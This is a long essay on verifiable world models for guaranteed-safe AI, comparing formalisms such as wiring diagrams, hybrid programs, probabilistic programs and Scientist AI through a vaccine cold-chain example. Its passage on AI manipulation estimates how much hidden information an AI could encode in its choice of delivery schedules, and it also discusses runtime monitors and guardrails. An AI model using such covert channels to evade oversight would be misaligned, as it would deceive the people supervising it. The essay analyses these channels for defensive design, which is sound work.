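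A rule that is too lenient causes no such trouble. HASH's truck model stops a truck from leaving once its driver has exceeded the legal limit, which HASH describes as nine hours of continuous driving. EU law normally limits driving to nine hours a day and requires a 45-minute break after four and a half hours. As HASH describes it, the rule also counts only the hours already driven, so a driver who has driven for eight hours could still set off on the model's 420 km motorway route. A program could therefore correctly prove that no truck in the model breaks this rule, even if real drivers following the same schedule would break the law every day.

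Someone who knows the regulations could find that error in minutes if the rule were shown in a form they could read. HASH and the other interface teams are working on tools for this, which would point reviewers to hidden assumptions and unusual cases. Reaching a shared understanding is slow even between people. Morinan says colleagues on the programme sometimes took a while to discover that they meant completely different things by "model" or "specification".

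A certificate also has to cover the system that is running. If a company proves its dispatcher safe and then updates the software, the old proof is still valid, but only for the program the company no longer runs. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems. A regulator would need good reason to believe that a proof applies to the running system, perhaps without seeing the company's code.

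## How would anyone know that the model matches the world?

A program that checks proofs can't check that real trucks and boxes behave as the model describes. Some critics of guaranteed safe AI think this defeats most of its purpose. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that using a world model, a specification and a verifier only shifts the difficulty to showing that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, would rather people spent their time working out directly what could go wrong.

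In a 2024 essay, Andrew Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance Mars rover. Before it landed, engineers exhaustively checked the digital design of part of its landing system. This ruled out certain design errors, but it proved nothing about the physical landing, or even about whether the computer would short-circuit. Dickson thinks guarantees about the physical world would need models far beyond current science. Proving that a new virus is harmless, for example, would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell.

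Defenders reply, as Agustin Martinez Suñe did to Dickson, that a certificate can state a bound on the probability of failure, and that this bound doesn't have to be zero. Dickson answered that for the worst threats the bound has to be very close to zero, because people will look for the one case that fails.

Better AI provers don't remove the need to check that a model matches the world. *AutoAssumption* (2026) describes a system that uses AI to discover algorithms for running machine-learning software and proves claims about them in Lean, a proof-checking program. Lean checks each proof against the problem statement, but a person must confirm that the statement matches what researchers in the field mean. And although a proof can show that an algorithm uses less memory, measuring whether a language model's answers are still good requires a benchmark.

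### Connections nobody declared

Libkind and Myers list among the basic ideas of their field that an open system interacts with its surroundings only through its interface. Composition depends on this idea, which lets an engineer use a part without knowing what is inside. But the idea is also a claim about the world, and no theorem about interfaces can establish it.

Computer memory is a well-known counterexample. A memory chip stores bits as electric charges arranged in rows, and programmers assume that reading one row doesn't change the others. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that reading a row many thousands of times in quick succession can flip bits in neighbouring rows. The effect, now called Rowhammer, appeared in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. A year later, researchers at Google used it to let an ordinary program take control of a Linux computer. A proof that the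 program never writes to protected memory would have been correct, but the program still changed that memory by repeatedly reading other rows.

One missing connection can also undo a guarantee about a cold chain. Take the two cold rooms that share a wall. The largest long-run deviation *d* from 5°C combines what a room keeps, what it picks up from its neighbour, and the effect of the weather and the door:

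*d* = 0.5*d* + 0.2*d* + 0.8

so *d* is about 2.7°C, which is within the allowed 3°C. Now suppose both cooling units blow their waste heat into the same closed corridor, and nobody put the corridor in the model. If each room picks up another tenth of its neighbour's deviation this way, *d* rises to 4°C and the vaccines can reach 9°C. If it picks up another three tenths, there is no limit at all.

A model with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts. If the wiring diagram connects 2,000 of these pairs, leaving each of the other 497,500 unconnected is an assumption that neither part directly affects the other. A model written as a single block can leave out the same effects, so this isn't a reason to avoid composition. With a wiring diagram, a reviewer can at least list the missing connections.

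Energy accounting can reveal some undeclared ports. If a machine's stored energy rises by more than its declared ports supply, it must have another port. This method works for a corridor full of hot air, but it wouldn't have exposed Rowhammer, where the disturbance is tiny compared with the power a chip normally uses.

People can add a connection to the model once they know about it. Steve Omohundro, a defender of provably safe systems, proposed modelling Rowhammer electrically and rewriting programs so that they never read memory in a dangerous pattern. That could protect existing chips, but nobody could have done it before discovering the effect.

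### The price of caution

Ammann replies to both critics in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that a model has to be accurate but not exact. For example, a model that only puts a temperature below 50 degrees is accurate whether the temperature is 20 or 49. Such a model is an over-approximation, so whatever is safe in the model is safe in reality.

Ammann applies this to Dickson's virus. To show that a virus can't infect people, one could model a patch of cell membrane about 200 nanometres across and check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, looking for any pair that would let the virus in. This wouldn't require simulating a body, so it is a much smaller problem than Dickson's, though still a very hard one. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and it covers only infection, whereas a piece of DNA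 could instead cause harm by making bacteria produce a poison.

Cautious estimates weaken a proof's guarantee more when parts affect each other. In the cold-room example, engineers would have to measure the fractions 0.5 and 0.2, and a safe proof has to use the highest values their measurements allow.

| Possible error in each fraction | Own deviation kept | Neighbour's deviation picked up | Proved limit on deviation |
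|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.7°C |
| 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 3.1°C |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 4.0°C |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 8.0°C |
| 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.35 | none |

The real rooms are equally safe in every row. With an error of 0.02, the proof can no longer show that they stay within 3°C, and with an error of 0.15 it gives no limit at all. In a ring, where each room has two neighbours, an error of 0.04 in each fraction is enough to remove the limit.

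In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that over-approximations can be both sound and useful. That seems too strong for two cold rooms with good thermometers, but the table supports a weaker version of the complaint, because the margin for error shrinks as the connections get stronger or more numerous. Soundness also depends on the assumption about the world that the true fraction never exceeds 0.52, even in a heatwave or after a seal wears out.

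### Ranges of probabilities

Sometimes nobody knows a probability well enough to give it a single number. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) says world models should handle this "Knightian" uncertainty as well as ordinary chance. One way is to use a set of possible probabilities, called imprecise probability, and require the guarantee to hold for all of them.

For example, a modeller who doesn't know how often a district officer will override the schedule could allow for any rate from 0 to 20% of trips. If one override in 50 spoils the vaccines, overrides spoil at most 0.4% of shipments. Using the range is more honest than assuming 5%, and the ministry may still find the 0.4% limit useful.

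Sets of probabilities can cover some undeclared connections. Suppose two clinics' refrigerators each fail on 1% to 3% of days. If the failures are independent, both refrigerators fail on at most 0.09% of days. If the model allows any relationship between the failures, the upper bound is 3%, about 33 times as high. That bound holds even if the clinics share a power line that the model omits.

But the set has to contain the right events. If the officer in the model can only send a truck or hold it, no range of probabilities covers an officer who diverts the truck to another district. For someone trying to cause harm, the only safe range is 0 to 100%, and safety then has to hold whatever that person does. This is often possible in software, where a program can receive only certain inputs, but it is much harder on a road.

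### Testing the parts

Engineers can compare a real part with its model before they rely on the model. In conformance testing, they feed the part many inputs and check whether the model allows each response. A single forbidden response shows that the model is wrong. If they find none, they have some evidence for the model, but how much depends on which inputs they tried.

*Algebraic World Model* (2026) combines this kind of test with proof. An AI explores an unfamiliar environment, writes down explicit rules for how it works, and proves in Lean what those rules make possible or impossible. If something then happens that the AI proved impossible, at least one rule must be wrong, because Lean has already checked the reasoning. The AI can find that rule and explore further. This is an advantage of explicit models, but a ministry using one could discover a wrong rule only after it had spoiled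 a shipment.

Showing that failures are rare takes an enormous amount of testing. If a refrigerator runs for 3,000 days without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails on at most about one day in 1,000. For a chain of 1,000 such refrigerators, the union bound on the chance that at least one fails on a given day is then about 1, which guarantees nothing. Establishing a limit of one in a million per refrigerator would take about three million days without a failure. A manufacturer could collect that by watching 1,000 refrigerators for about eight years, provided that they are all alike and later ones have the same design.

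Testing parts one at a time also misses interactions between them. For example, repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can flip bits in a nearby row, a fault called Rowhammer. Engineers would never find it by testing each row separately. They would have to test rows in pairs, and a system with 1,000 parts has nearly half a million pairs. Testing the whole system helps, but it brings back some of the work that composition was supposed to save.

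*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews work on learned world models and concludes that accurate predictions alone can't establish their safety either. An error can enter through a sensor, the model's memory or the way a planner uses a forecast, and can persist when the model updates itself. For example, a model could predict box temperatures to within 0.1°C on average and still be wrong on the few days when the cooling fails.

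### Watching for surprises

If tests can't find every error in advance, a monitor can look for errors while the system runs. It compares measurements with what the model allows, and hands control to a simpler backup when they don't match. Ammann suggests this for a table-tennis robot built by Google DeepMind. The robot's designers modelled the soft rubber on its bat as three springs. Nobody has proved how accurate the spring model is, but a monitor could detect bounces that the model rules out.

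The backup also makes the proof easier. In the "black-box simplex" design, a checker only has to show before each action that the backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards. The checker looks a couple of steps ahead, and it doesn't require a proof that the AI will always act safely or any knowledge of how the AI works.

Hatfield-Dodds likes monitors but says they would be pointless if we really had a guarantee. This is a fair criticism of the word "guaranteed", but not a good argument against combining proofs with monitors, because the monitor tests the model that the proof depends on.

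The bigger difficulty is that the backup's safety depends on a model too. Suppose a cold box has travelled for eight hours in air at 40°C and has warmed from 4°C to about 6.8°C, as the model allows. Then its lid cracks and heat leaks in twice as fast. A thermometer soon reveals the problem, and the backup plan is to drive to the nearest cold store, three hours away. The vaccines arrive at about 8.7°C. Even continuing to the clinic, two hours away, would take them slightly over the limit. The designer has to plan for a cracked lid from the start and set a much earlier point for turning back.

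The monitor can also detect only problems that appear in its measurements, and it must not share the fault it is looking for. A monitor that uses the same memory chip as the dispatcher could lose its own data to Rowhammer. A controller can stop a pump, but some actions have no backup, because it can't take back a message that someone has read or a virus that has left the laboratory.

### Which parts of the world are within reach?

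Ammann says the approach works best where the science is solid and small errors don't grow chaotically. She names electrical grids, supply chains and research planning as good candidates. She excludes chatbots. She also excludes problems that depend on what particular people do, unless there are enough people for their differences to average out.

| Domain | What helps the modeller | What the model is likely to miss |
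|---|---|---|
| Power converters | Known physics, and units that engineers can test | Ageing parts and interference between units |
| Warehouses and deliveries | Countable stock and daily records | Informal workarounds, theft and borrowed vehicles |
| Epidemics | Averages over many people | Changes in behaviour once people see a forecast |
| Markets | Accounts that must balance | Traders who learn how the controller works |
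| New viruses | Laboratory tests of single proteins | Effects in a whole body |
| Persuasion | Very little | Most of what changes a person's mind |

The last few rows are harder partly because people, unlike refrigerators, may change their behavior when a certificate is published. For example, a thief who reads that the guarantee assumes at most one break-in a month may plan two.

Hatfield-Dodds's best objection is that advocates use closed, well-understood domains to show that the approach is feasible, but powerful AI in general to explain why it matters. Ammann, for instance, wants to use AI systems that might be able to manipulate the people who talk to them. Another commenter asked how anyone would write a sound over-approximation of human psychology.

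She proposes limiting what the AI can communicate, so that nobody needs the psychological model. If a problem has exactly one correct answer and the AI must prove both that its answer is correct and that no other is, the AI can only give that answer or refuse. That choice carries at most one bit of information, which leaves almost no room for a hidden message.

But most practical problems have many acceptable answers. If there are a million safe delivery schedules for tomorrow, the AI's choice among them can carry about 20 bits of hidden information. A year of daily schedules could hide roughly 900 characters of text. Ammann would accept a limit on the amount of hidden information where requiring a unique answer is too strict, for example by having ordinary software pick the schedule from a short list. This protects against messages hidden in the schedule, but it doesn't help with an AI whose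 job is to advise or teach people.

Designers can also simplify the problem by restricting what the machine can do. Hatfield-Dodds mocked the idea of proving that a DNA synthesiser makes only safe DNA, which would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro replied that the proof would only need to show that the machine refuses any sequence not on a list approved by a biosafety board. That seems achievable for the software, but the board would still have to judge whether each sequence is safe, and the guarantee would be only as good as its judgment.

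The programme's aims have become more modest for the hardest subjects. For climate, epidemics and the economy, the May 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI* does not aim for certified autonomous control, and suggests that the goal may have to shift from correctness to consistency. For instance, a program could check that the health and transport parts of a model use the same population figures, even if nobody can prove that the model's forecasts are right.

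Other defenders have also moved towards software. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that physical, digital and even social systems could be modelled precisely. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, concentrates on having AI write code with a proof that it is correct, and reports success rates from 27% to 82% depending on the language. Dalrymple has also turned to other work. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), this is because global coordination on safe uses of AI no longer seems plausible, rather than because of the critics. Dalrymple still considers verified software and the tools for producing it essential.

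### When the parts and connections change

A cold chain's wiring changes often. Drivers move boxes between trucks, clinics open and close, and a power cut changes what a refrigerator can do. Smithe (2024) points out in *Structured Active Inference* that getting on a bicycle or driving off in a car changes what a person can do and observe, and that the agent models Smithe works with have no standard way to describe this.

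Smithe uses interfaces that depend on the system's current mode. These are written as polynomials, with one term for each mode and an exponent for the number of inputs available in it. Suppose a clinic with mains power can receive stock, send stock or wait, while a clinic on its generator can only refuel or wait. Its interface is

*p* = *y*³ + *y*²

A second construction describes a system whose output is a wiring diagram. A dispatcher that assigns boxes to trucks is an example, because each assignment determines which truck's temperature affects which box. Smithe presented all this as work in progress.

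With good contracts, such changes needn't require new proofs. There are about 95 trillion ways to assign 20 boxes to five trucks, but if every truck's contract guarantees a cargo temperature between 10 and 40°C, and every box's contract assumes no more than that, one proof covers every assignment.

However, the contracts have to include enough history. A box that has spent ten hours in one truck can't be allowed another ten in the next, because the vaccines could reach about 10.5°C even though each trip looked safe separately. The composition rule forbids this by requiring a part to be in a safe starting state when it joins, but the rule only helps if someone records how warm the box already is.

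Modes and changing wires also cover only changes the modeller foresaw. If a clinic borrows a pick-up truck that isn't in the model, no contract applies to it. The safest response is to treat the truck as unknown and refuse to certify the trip, but then the vaccines may not go out that day.

### Can anyone check a large diagram?

Every reply so far relies on people to notice what is missing or wrong. Diagrams are supposed to make this easier, and some evidence suggests that dividing them into parts helps. In 2008 Hajo Reijers and Jan Mendling tested professional modellers on real business process diagrams and found that they seemed to understand the diagrams better when these were split into subprocesses. But understanding a diagram is easier than judging whether it is true, and the modellers weren't asked to check whether the business really worked that way.

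Mendling, Reijers and van der Aalst advise splitting any process model with more than 50 elements, because larger ones are more likely than not to contain a formal error. Software can catch many of those errors, but not a wrong value of *k* or a missing corridor.

Even experts miss mistakes in small diagrams. Libkind and Myers missed one in their box counter, and Everdij and Blom missed one in the landing rule of their aircraft model. Both mistakes are easy to see once someone tries a concrete case, which suggests that auditors should run the model on awkward examples as well as read it. ARIA is funding review tools that are meant to help with this.

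Writing the model differently may expose different assumptions. In *AutoAssumption*, the AI chooses which assumptions to state for each algorithm, and it may leave others unstated, such as those about the graphics processor's layout. A second attempt could prove the same result from a different list of assumptions. Two independent teams could therefore model the same depot and compare their lists, although both might miss the same assumption.

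Checking for missing connections would take the longest. At one minute per pair, the 497,500 unconnected pairs in the 1,000-part model would take one person about four years of full-time work. Auditors could shorten the work by grouping parts that share a building, a power supply or a piece of software, and checking only within each group. Someone would still have to think of a corridor as something two cold rooms can share.

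## Which other foundations could carry a verifiable world model?

Builders of a world model could start from programs, probabilities or data instead of parts and their connections. The same five tests apply: what the formalism can express, whether models compose, whether guarantees compose, how much work checking takes, and whether people can audit the result.

### Hybrid programs

A hybrid automaton is a hybrid system whose modes and jumps involve no chance. André Platzer of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology writes such systems as short programs and proves claims about them in differential dynamic logic. The cold box, for instance, becomes

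α = (*E* := ∗; ?(10 ≤ *E* ≤ 40); {*T*′ = 0.01(*E* − *T*), *t*′ = 1 & *t* ≤ 10})∗

The first instruction sets the outside temperature to any value, and the test after it discards values outside the range. The equation then runs for any length of time, as long as the clock *t* stays at or below ten hours. The final star repeats all this any number of times, so the weather can keep changing. In this logic, [α]*P* means that *P* is true after every possible run of α. The claim to prove is

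*T* = 4 and *t* = 0 imply [α](2 ≤ *T* ≤ 8)

The proof needs a condition that every round preserves. The condition 4 ≤ *T* ≤ 4 + 0.36*t* works for the same reasons as in the original ten-hour proof. KeYmaera X, a free theorem prover for this logic, can check each step.

It is best known for its use on ACAS X, a US system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X takes its advice from a huge table of scores. Checking the table directly would involve at least half a trillion cases, according to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021). Platzer's group instead proved which advice is safe in which positions.

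The aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Suppose both are flying level at the same height, and one pilot is advised to climb at 1,500 feet a minute. If the pilot accelerates upward at a quarter of gravity, the minimum the model assumes, the aircraft gains 100 feet in about 5.6 seconds. If the other aircraft flies straight on, the advice is safe as long as the two are more than 5.6 seconds from coming within 500 feet horizontally. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, Platzer and colleagues compared such safe regions with the real system and found cases where its advice conflicted with their theorem.

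Those first proofs assumed that the other aircraft flies in a straight line. Cleaveland and colleagues dropped this assumption by treating the encounter as a game. They proved that the pilot can avoid a collision whatever the other aircraft does within stated limits, even though the pilot must choose an acceleration first. The limits are necessary because nobody can guarantee escape from a more manoeuvrable aircraft. A health ministry could similarly model the district officer as a player who may do anything the rules allow, without guessing how likely each action is.

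Such proofs have taken a lot of human effort. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the earlier ACAS X proof needed hundreds of hours. Its own method works out an explicit safe region automatically. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) also reduces the manual work by turning the results of automatic reachability analysis into proofs in Platzer's logic.

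A proof about a hybrid program does not show that the real software behaves like the program. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) addresses this gap for open-source self-driving software. It models the vehicle as a loop of control steps and continuous motion, and supplements the proof with a runtime monitor.

The logic composes well when programs run in sequence or as alternatives. To prove [α; β]*P*, it is enough to prove [α][β]*P*, and to prove a claim about a choice between two programs, it is enough to prove it for each. A truck and a box that exchange heat are harder to compose because their equations must evolve together as one system. Simon Lunel and colleagues have proposed a way to combine such programs and their proofs, but it isn't part of the basic logic.

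The standard version also has no probabilities. It can model a truck that may break down at any moment, but no schedule is safe in that model. Platzer published a stochastic extension in 2011, though the ACAS X proofs don't use it.

### Probabilistic programs and causal graphs

A probabilistic program is ordinary code that can also draw random values and take observations into account. Suppose one cold box in ten has a cracked lid. A temperature logger reads above 7°C on 80% of trips with a cracked lid and 5% of trips with a sound one. After one such reading, the probability of a crack is

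(0.1 × 0.8)/(0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.64

The modeller writes down only the first three numbers, and a general-purpose inference program computes the rest, even for models with thousands of variables. Measurements keep correcting the estimates, which is an advantage over a fixed model.

One success is NET-VISA, which looks for nuclear tests in signals from a worldwide network of seismic stations. It uses a probability model of where events happen, how their waves travel and how often stations miss them. In 2013 Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth reported that NET-VISA missed about 60% fewer events than the system then in use.

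NET-VISA's results are estimates. Most inference programs rely on sampling, and exact calculation can take exponential time even when every variable has only two possible values. In 2022 Raven Beutner, Luke Ong and Fabian Zaiser published a method that computes proven upper and lower bounds on the probabilities for some programs. Programs can call each other, so the models compose easily, and their failure limits can be added using the union bound. But every unknown choice needs a probability, as in an SDCPN.

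A world model also has to predict the effects of actions, and records of past decisions can be misleading about those effects. Suppose half of all days are hot, and dispatchers make 90% of their refrigerated trips but only 10% of their ordinary trips on hot days.

| Share of shipments spoiled | Hot days | Cool days | In the records | If used every day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerated truck | 4% | 1% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
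| Ordinary truck | 10% | 2% | 2.8% | 6% |

Refrigerated trucks look worse in the records only because they do the hard trips. A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effects, here from weather to both truck and spoilage, and from truck to spoilage. Judea Pearl's adjustment formula then gives the last column:

P(spoiled | do(truck)) = Σ P(spoiled | truck, weather) × P(weather)

The sum runs over kinds of weather, and "do" means that someone sets the truck regardless of the weather. In 2006 two groups of researchers proved that Pearl's rules can derive every causal effect that a graph and ordinary records determine. But the formula is wrong if the graph omits something that affects both the truck and the spoilage, such as drivers who take the good trucks and the good roads. Standard causal graphs also can't contain loops, so a modeller who wants to represent feedback needs a separate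 copy of each variable for every time step.

### Learned models with error bounds

A neural network can learn how boxes warm up without anyone writing an equation, but a proof that uses the network needs a limit on its error. Suppose each predicted step adds an error of at most ε, and the network multiplies errors in its input by at most *L*. After *n* steps the total error is at most

ε(1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*ⁿ⁻¹)

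With ε = 0.01°C, the error never exceeds 0.1°C if *L* = 0.9, but the limit rises to 11.6°C after 50 steps if *L* = 1.1. Errors can also grow when modellers connect different networks. If the first is accurate to 0.3°C, and the second doubles input errors and adds 0.1°C of its own, the pair is accurate only to 0.7°C.

When the equations are known, a solver can prove the value of ε. In 2022, Alessandro Abate, Alec Edwards and Mirco Giacobbe trained a network to imitate a complicated system, used a solver to prove a limit ε on the difference between the two everywhere in a region, and added that limit to the network as a disturbance. The result is an over-approximation of the original system in the form of a hybrid automaton with simple equations, which an existing program could check. On standard test problems, the method did about as well as a leading conventional tool.

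When nobody knows the equations, the limit on the network's error has to come from data. Conformal prediction sets this limit by ranking the network's errors on past trips that were not used for training. With 99 such trips, the error on the next trip has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th smallest, because the new trip is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The method works for any network, however opaque, but it assumes that the next trip is of the same kind as the others. A dispatcher can break that assumption by choosing the trips on which the network is too optimistic.

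*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) likewise concludes that learned models need control theory or formal verification before they can offer guarantees. It adds that wear and heat can change the machine itself and undermine earlier guarantees.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build a general predictor that has no goals. LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025, calls it Scientist AI. It would be a Bayesian world model that learns from text and measurements instead of starting from hand-built parts.

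*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the July 2026 version of the theory. The first stage relabels the training data. "The vaccines stayed cold" becomes "the driver reported that the vaccines stayed cold", while direct measurements, computations and proofs count as facts. A Predictor then learns to estimate how probable any statement is, given others. Another component, the Explainer, suggests unobserved facts that might explain the evidence, such as a cracked lid, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is.

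The Predictor could serve as a guardrail for an AI dispatcher. It would compare the chance of harm if a truck leaves with the chance if nothing happens, and block the action if the log-odds of harm rise by more than a set threshold. For example, going from a 1% to a 2% chance of spoilage raises the log-odds by about 0.7.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

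P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among random ones with similar training scores, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. They argue that *R* is tiny because causing serious harm would take many coordinated wrong answers, and they expect *C* to be small because training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. These arguments are about a design, and no finished system exists in which to measure either number.

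The bound is about the AI's motives, so it doesn't guarantee that the vaccines stay cold. It doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or show whether the data are good enough to reveal a hazard. A Predictor with no evidence about cracked lids could honestly approve a shipment that spoils. Calculating exact Bayesian answers is usually infeasible, so the Predictor has to approximate them. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the system stays safe when several Predictors interact.

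LawZero describes the predictions as transparent, auditable and verifiable. Explanations in ordinary language might suit a refrigeration engineer better than a Petri net would. But according to the July paper, some of what the network represents internally may never appear in an explanation.

In September 2026, Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million in funding for the project, according to LawZero. NVIDIA had donated computing resources in July for training and evaluating core components at scale. The papers on LawZero's research page don't include a test of a complete Scientist AI.

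*AI and World Models* (2026) argues that if Scientist AI is feasible, so is an "Engineer AI" that designs devices and produces safety proofs for them, which are then checked without AI. Both would need a world model, so they share many difficulties. They could also help each other. For example, a Scientist AI might estimate from records how much heat the boxes leak, and a proof could then cover the whole plausible range.

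### One language or many?

If everyone used one formalism, they could share tools, training and proofs. Software verification partly works this way. Programs such as Boogie and Why3 each provide a common language into which people translate code from several programming languages, so they can use the same provers for all of them.

A translation can leave out a fault in the original code, though. A standard Java integer can't exceed 2,147,483,647, and adding one to that gives a large negative number. A controller that stores distances in micrometres in such an integer would therefore fail at about 2.1 km. KeYmaera X uses ideal real numbers, which have no such limit, so a careless translation would remove the fault and the proof wouldn't cover it.

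In *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Ulbrich and colleagues (2025) join two logics without translating one into the other. In their example, a Java program brakes a car that is approaching a stop sign. A Java prover handles the program, KeYmaera X handles the car's motion, and a shared condition links the Java variables to the physical ones. If the condition still holds after one step of the program followed by one stretch of driving, it holds after any number of rounds. They used the proof assistant Isabelle to check that their rules for joining the logics are sound. They also proved that, under common assumptions, the combined system is no harder to reason about than the separate languages and the data they share. But they don't have a practical tool yet, and even this small example was too large to prove reliably by hand.

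Ammann also favours using many languages, and warns that choosing any single one would "prematurely cap the scope" of ARIA's programme. The programme's common substrate is supposed to allow infinitely many states, chance, and uncertainty without known probabilities. It also reduces the number of translators needed. Ten languages need 90 translators if each translates directly into every other, but only 20 if each translates to and from the substrate.

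Someone still has to build that layer and prove those 20 translations correct. A mistake in the layer could affect all ten languages, much as the flaw in decorated cospans affected several kinds of model. A ministry that needs a model next year would do better to pick one existing language and accept its limits.

### Which rivals could a categorical framework host?

Most of the other foundations could, in principle, carry a verifiable world model. Ammann's list of languages for the substrate includes hybrid automata and probabilistic graphical models, which include causal graphs. In 2019 Bart Jacobs, Aleks Kissinger and Fabio Zanasi showed that a causal intervention amounts to cutting a string diagram and inserting a new piece. Neural networks fit too, though Ammann wants the framework to keep their internal structure visible so that programs can store and analyse them efficiently. Scientist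 AI could appear as a single box that outputs probabilities, but nobody could yet write a useful contract for the box.

Hosting would give hybrid programs a standard way to connect systems that run side by side, which they currently lack. An engineer could prove in KeYmaera X that a box stays cold, then use the result as that part's certificate in a larger diagram. The framework wouldn't find the condition 4 ≤ *T* ≤ 4 + 0.36*t*, make a neural network more accurate or supply a missing arrow in a causal graph. Two languages can also be joined without category theory, as Teuber and colleagues do, but their method covers programs that take turns, not parts that continuously exchange heat.

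| Formalism | What it expresses | Do models compose? | Do guarantees compose? | Cost of checking | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port-Hamiltonian systems, bond graphs | Energy and smooth change, not dispatch decisions | Yes, through ports | Yes for passivity, but bounds loosen | Low for energy bounds | Physical quantities are explicit |
| Ordinary Petri nets | Countable events, without a clock | Yes, at places or transitions | Yes for matching invariants, not for reachability summaries | Low for invariants, extreme for reachability | Diagrams are readable if small |
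| SDCPNs | Events, continuous change and chance | Partly; the theory is unfinished | Not yet | Mostly simulation | Each rule is explicit |
| Hybrid programs | Events, continuous change and opponents; chance needs an extension | Yes in sequence, harder side by side | Yes in sequence | Undecidable in general; large proofs have taken hundreds of hours | Equations and assumptions are explicit |
| Probabilistic programs, causal graphs | Chance, evidence and effects of actions | Yes | Failure limits add up | Usually sampling; exact answers can take exponential time | Assumptions are explicit, missing causes are not |
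| Learned models with error bounds | Whatever the data cover | Yes | Only while errors stay small | Rises quickly with the number of variables | Opaque, but testable against data |
| Scientist AI | Anything people can state in words | Unknown for several Predictors | Unknown | Exact answers are infeasible | Explanations in words, opaque network |
| Categorical framework | Whatever its languages express | Yes | Only with a theorem for each property | Depends on the language | Declared connections are visible |
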